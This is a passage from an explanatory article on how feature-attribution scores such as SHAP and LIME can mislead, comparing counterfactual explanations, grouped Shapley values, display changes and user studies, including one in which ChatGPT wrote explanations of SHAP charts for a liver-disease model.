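| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

The paper concludes that the new method beats the alternatives on all three data sets, but in this comparison it did slightly worse on both sets of loans when users could change only one feature. The gains may also come partly from the arrows, whose directions were tailored to the user's case in the new method but based on correlations across the whole training set in ordinary SHAP.

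With one neighbour instead of 100, the home equity results fell to between −6.4 and −31.7. The extra computing time is negligible, but someone has to choose the number of neighbours and the measure of closeness.

Choosing similar neighbours can also create new zeros. Suppose a refused applicant earns €30,000 and her accepted neighbours also average €30,000. In a linear model, income scores zero and gets no arrow, even if another €5,000 would reverse the decision. The simulated users never change a feature that scores zero, like readers who assume it isn't worth changing. The test shows which background leads such users to reverse decisions with smaller changes, but not how often they miss an even smaller change that would work.

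### Stating what would change the outcome

A lender could instead give an applicant a counterfactual explanation, such as "With €5,000 more income, we would have accepted you." A program finds this by searching for a slightly altered copy of the instance that gets a different outcome. Such an explanation can name a feature regardless of its influence score. In the earlier points example, factor A was not below average, but 20 more points on it would have been enough to change the outcome.

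*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) illustrates the difference with a model that outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Both features range evenly from 0 to 1, and both equal 1 in the instance being explained. The last row uses DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals at once.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
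|---|---|---|
| SHAP, baseline of medians | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Share of DiCE's counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |

In the first row, x₂ scores zero even though lowering it to 0.49 would change the outcome. It scores zero because replacing it with its median, 0.5, leaves the sum exactly at the threshold, not because its value is typical (x₂ is at its maximum). If the median were 0.49, each feature would score 0.5.

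To find out how often high scores identify features that could change an outcome, Mothilal and Tan ran counterfactual searches on 200 test cases from each of several data sets. They used two measures:

- Necessity is the share of searches that succeed when the program can change only the feature in question.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the success rate when the program must leave that feature alone but can change all the others.

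In a set of German credit records with 20 features, none of the three features ranked highest by LIME or SHAP had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together almost always changed the outcome. Sufficiency was close to zero, meaning the program could nearly always change the outcome while leaving a top feature unchanged. The Adult income data gave similar but less pronounced results.

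Lending Club loans were different because one feature, the grade the company gives each loan, dominated. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to find one counterfactual. But DiCE could usually find a counterfactual without changing the top feature, and that feature's sufficiency stayed below 20%.

The comparison with the remaining features is uneven because a program has far more freedom with 17 features than with one. The SHAP results also depend on a baseline of medians, which Mothilal and Tan used to save computing time. Any feature at its median scores exactly zero and can't reach the top three. Mothilal and Tan acknowledge that this choice may weaken SHAP, but LIME doesn't use that baseline and its top features also had low necessity.

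In most of the tests, changing a higher-ranked feature was more likely to reverse the outcome than changing a lower-ranked one. One exception was hospital data with 222 features, where changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of those cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity level a triage nurse had assigned to the patient.

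Counterfactuals can draw attention to features with low scores, but they don't always lead to useful advice. In the German credit data, DiCE most often changed how many loans the applicant already had at the bank and how many people the applicant supported. LIME had ranked these features 13th and 18th. An applicant might be able to repay a loan, but advising them to support fewer people wouldn't be sensible. The tests also assumed that each feature could change without affecting the others.

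The number of counterfactuals shown also matters. Albini and colleagues point out that a single one may not suit the person, while a long list may be too much to take in. An applicant told only that €5,000 more income would be enough may wrongly conclude that nothing else would help. A lender could reduce that risk by describing a few realistic alternatives and saying that others exist.

### Scoring groups of features together

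Some scores are small because several related features share one effect. Suppose a lender records monthly income, annual income and average bank deposits, which contain nearly the same information. If together they lower an applicant's estimated risk by 12 points, each might score −4. A chart of the largest scores could leave out all three, even though together they affect the estimate more than any feature shown.

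*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) avoids this split by treating each group of features as a single player in the Shapley calculation. The program reveals all the values in a group at once, so the three income features get one score of −12. The same approach helps when software turns one category, such as occupation, into a separate yes/no column for each possible answer. The reader then gets one score for occupation instead of dozens of small ones.

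Grouping also reduces calculation. With 50 features, each Shapley value is a sum of 2⁴⁹ terms. Putting the features into five groups cuts this to 2⁴ terms per group, which makes it practical to include every term, although the program still has to estimate each one.

However, a joint score can be near zero for the same reason as a single one. Jullum and colleagues prove that if the model adds up a separate effect for each group, and the groups are independent of one another, then

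score of a group = effect of the group's values − average effect of the group

If the applicant's income is average on all three measures and the measures have linear effects, the separate scores and the joint score are all zero. Opposing effects can also cancel within a group, as they did in the FAMILY and WEALTH groups in the Titanic example. Grouping can fix scores that are misleadingly small because several features split a large effect, but it can also hide large effects that were visible in the separate scores.

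A car insurance example shows how much detail can disappear. Jullum and colleagues trained a model on 10,302 customer records to predict whether a driver would make a claim. They divided the features into personal information, track record and details of the car, then explained the predictions for four drivers.

For a single mother of four who drove 27 miles to work, personal information raised the predicted risk the most. The paper attributes this to her commute and to two of her children also driving. For another woman, who drove 42 miles to work, personal information lowered the prediction. That group of features also included her age, her doctorate and having no children at home. If a long commute raises the risk, as the paper suggests for the first driver, the second driver's joint score hides this.

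Jullum and colleagues recognise that grouping features can conceal their individual contributions, and suggest explaining the same prediction with more than one set of groups. They call the resulting explanations intuitive but didn't test them with readers. Letting readers open a group to see the separate scores, as Främling's software does, would preserve more detail but would also require calculating those scores.

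### Changing the display

Some improvements don't change the scores. A chart title such as "Difference from the average applicant (14% risk)" would name the baseline, unlike "feature importance". This change would be easy to make, but there is little evidence that it would be enough. In the experiments by Collaris and colleagues, people did about equally well with a chart that showed the average prediction and one that didn't need to show it.

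A fixed axis that covered the model's full output range would make Främling's random scores of 0.004 and −0.001 almost invisible. But small scores sometimes matter. An applicant with an estimated risk of 29.4% needs to lower it by only 4.4 points to reach a 25% cutoff, a change that would appear as a short bar on a 100-point axis. Printing the numbers next to the bars would help.

Error bars would show when a score is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. But a narrow error bar around zero could make the original misreading worse. Suppose a feature with value x adds 0.4x to the prediction, its values in the background cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its value in the instance being explained is 0.5. The feature's score is then zero, and the table shows how precisely a program can estimate that score by comparing the instance with randomly drawn background cases.

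| Background cases used | Standard error of the score | Standard deviation of the individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.115 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.115 |

Using more cases shrinks the error bar around an average of zero, but the comparisons behind that average stay just as spread out. A reader who sees only the error bar may become more confident that the feature doesn't matter, so the chart would need to show the spread separately.

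The most direct fix is to show the range of outputs each feature could produce. In the test proposed earlier, readers couldn't tell feature A, which the model ignored, from feature B, which had an average value. Suppose B and C can each move the output up to 30 points above or below the average.

| Feature | Score against the average | Largest possible fall | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
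| A (ignored by the model) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (average value) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C (high value) | +20 | 50 | 10 |

Now A and B look different, and B has more room for improvement than C despite its lower score. Främling's potential influence plot contains the same information about falls and rises. It still has weaknesses, especially its dependence on the limits chosen for each feature.

### Tests with readers

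*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested a display close to this. Eighty people with little knowledge of AI or insurance advised a fictional customer about her car insurance quote. All saw a card for each feature with its SHAP score in euros. The researchers added two kinds of material, separately and together.

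The first kind, context, included an introduction to the system and how to read the cards, an expert's note on why each feature can affect insurance prices, and a card stating that the model didn't use gender. The second, exploration, let people reorder the cards and open a page showing the price for other values of a feature. In one example, a price of €187.22 would fall to €143.91 with one model of car and rise to €236.81 with another.

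Participants judged 22 statements as true or false, or answered "I don't know". They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

| Version | Average correct answers out of 22 | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

People given context averaged 15.49 correct answers, compared with 14.34 for people without it. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Exploration had no significant effect on correct answers, which averaged 14.68 with it and 15.13 without it. Both additions significantly increased satisfaction, so people can like an explanation more without understanding it any better.

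This isn't strong evidence against showing a feature's range. The statements covered which features affected the quote, whether they raised or lowered it, and whether their effects would differ for another person. None covered what a score near zero meant or how the price would change if a feature's value were different, which was what the extra page showed. Bove and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the opposite pattern, in which interacting with a model improved understanding but not satisfaction.

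Generated text has even less evidence behind it. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) describe a software package that sends ChatGPT SHAP scores and charts, along with descriptions of the features and the model's purpose, so that it can write an explanation for the reader. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, with five laypeople and two doctors.

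The seven participants rated five statements, such as whether the explanation was clear, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Explanation | Laypeople's average | Doctors' average |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with text written for the context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. No questions tested their actual understanding, and seven people are too few to support a general conclusion. Even with the tailored text, the laypeople's average rating was only slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

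Clearer text can also spread the misreading. One chart in the study showed the average size of each blood test's scores over many patients. Albumin, a protein made by the liver, had a low average score, so ChatGPT wrote in its tailored explanation that the model "doesn't find it very influential." But about 90% of the people in the data were healthy, so a test that matters a lot for a few patients could still have a low average.

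Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient, so they added definitions of both to its instructions. A layperson reading the confused version could not easily have noticed the mistake.
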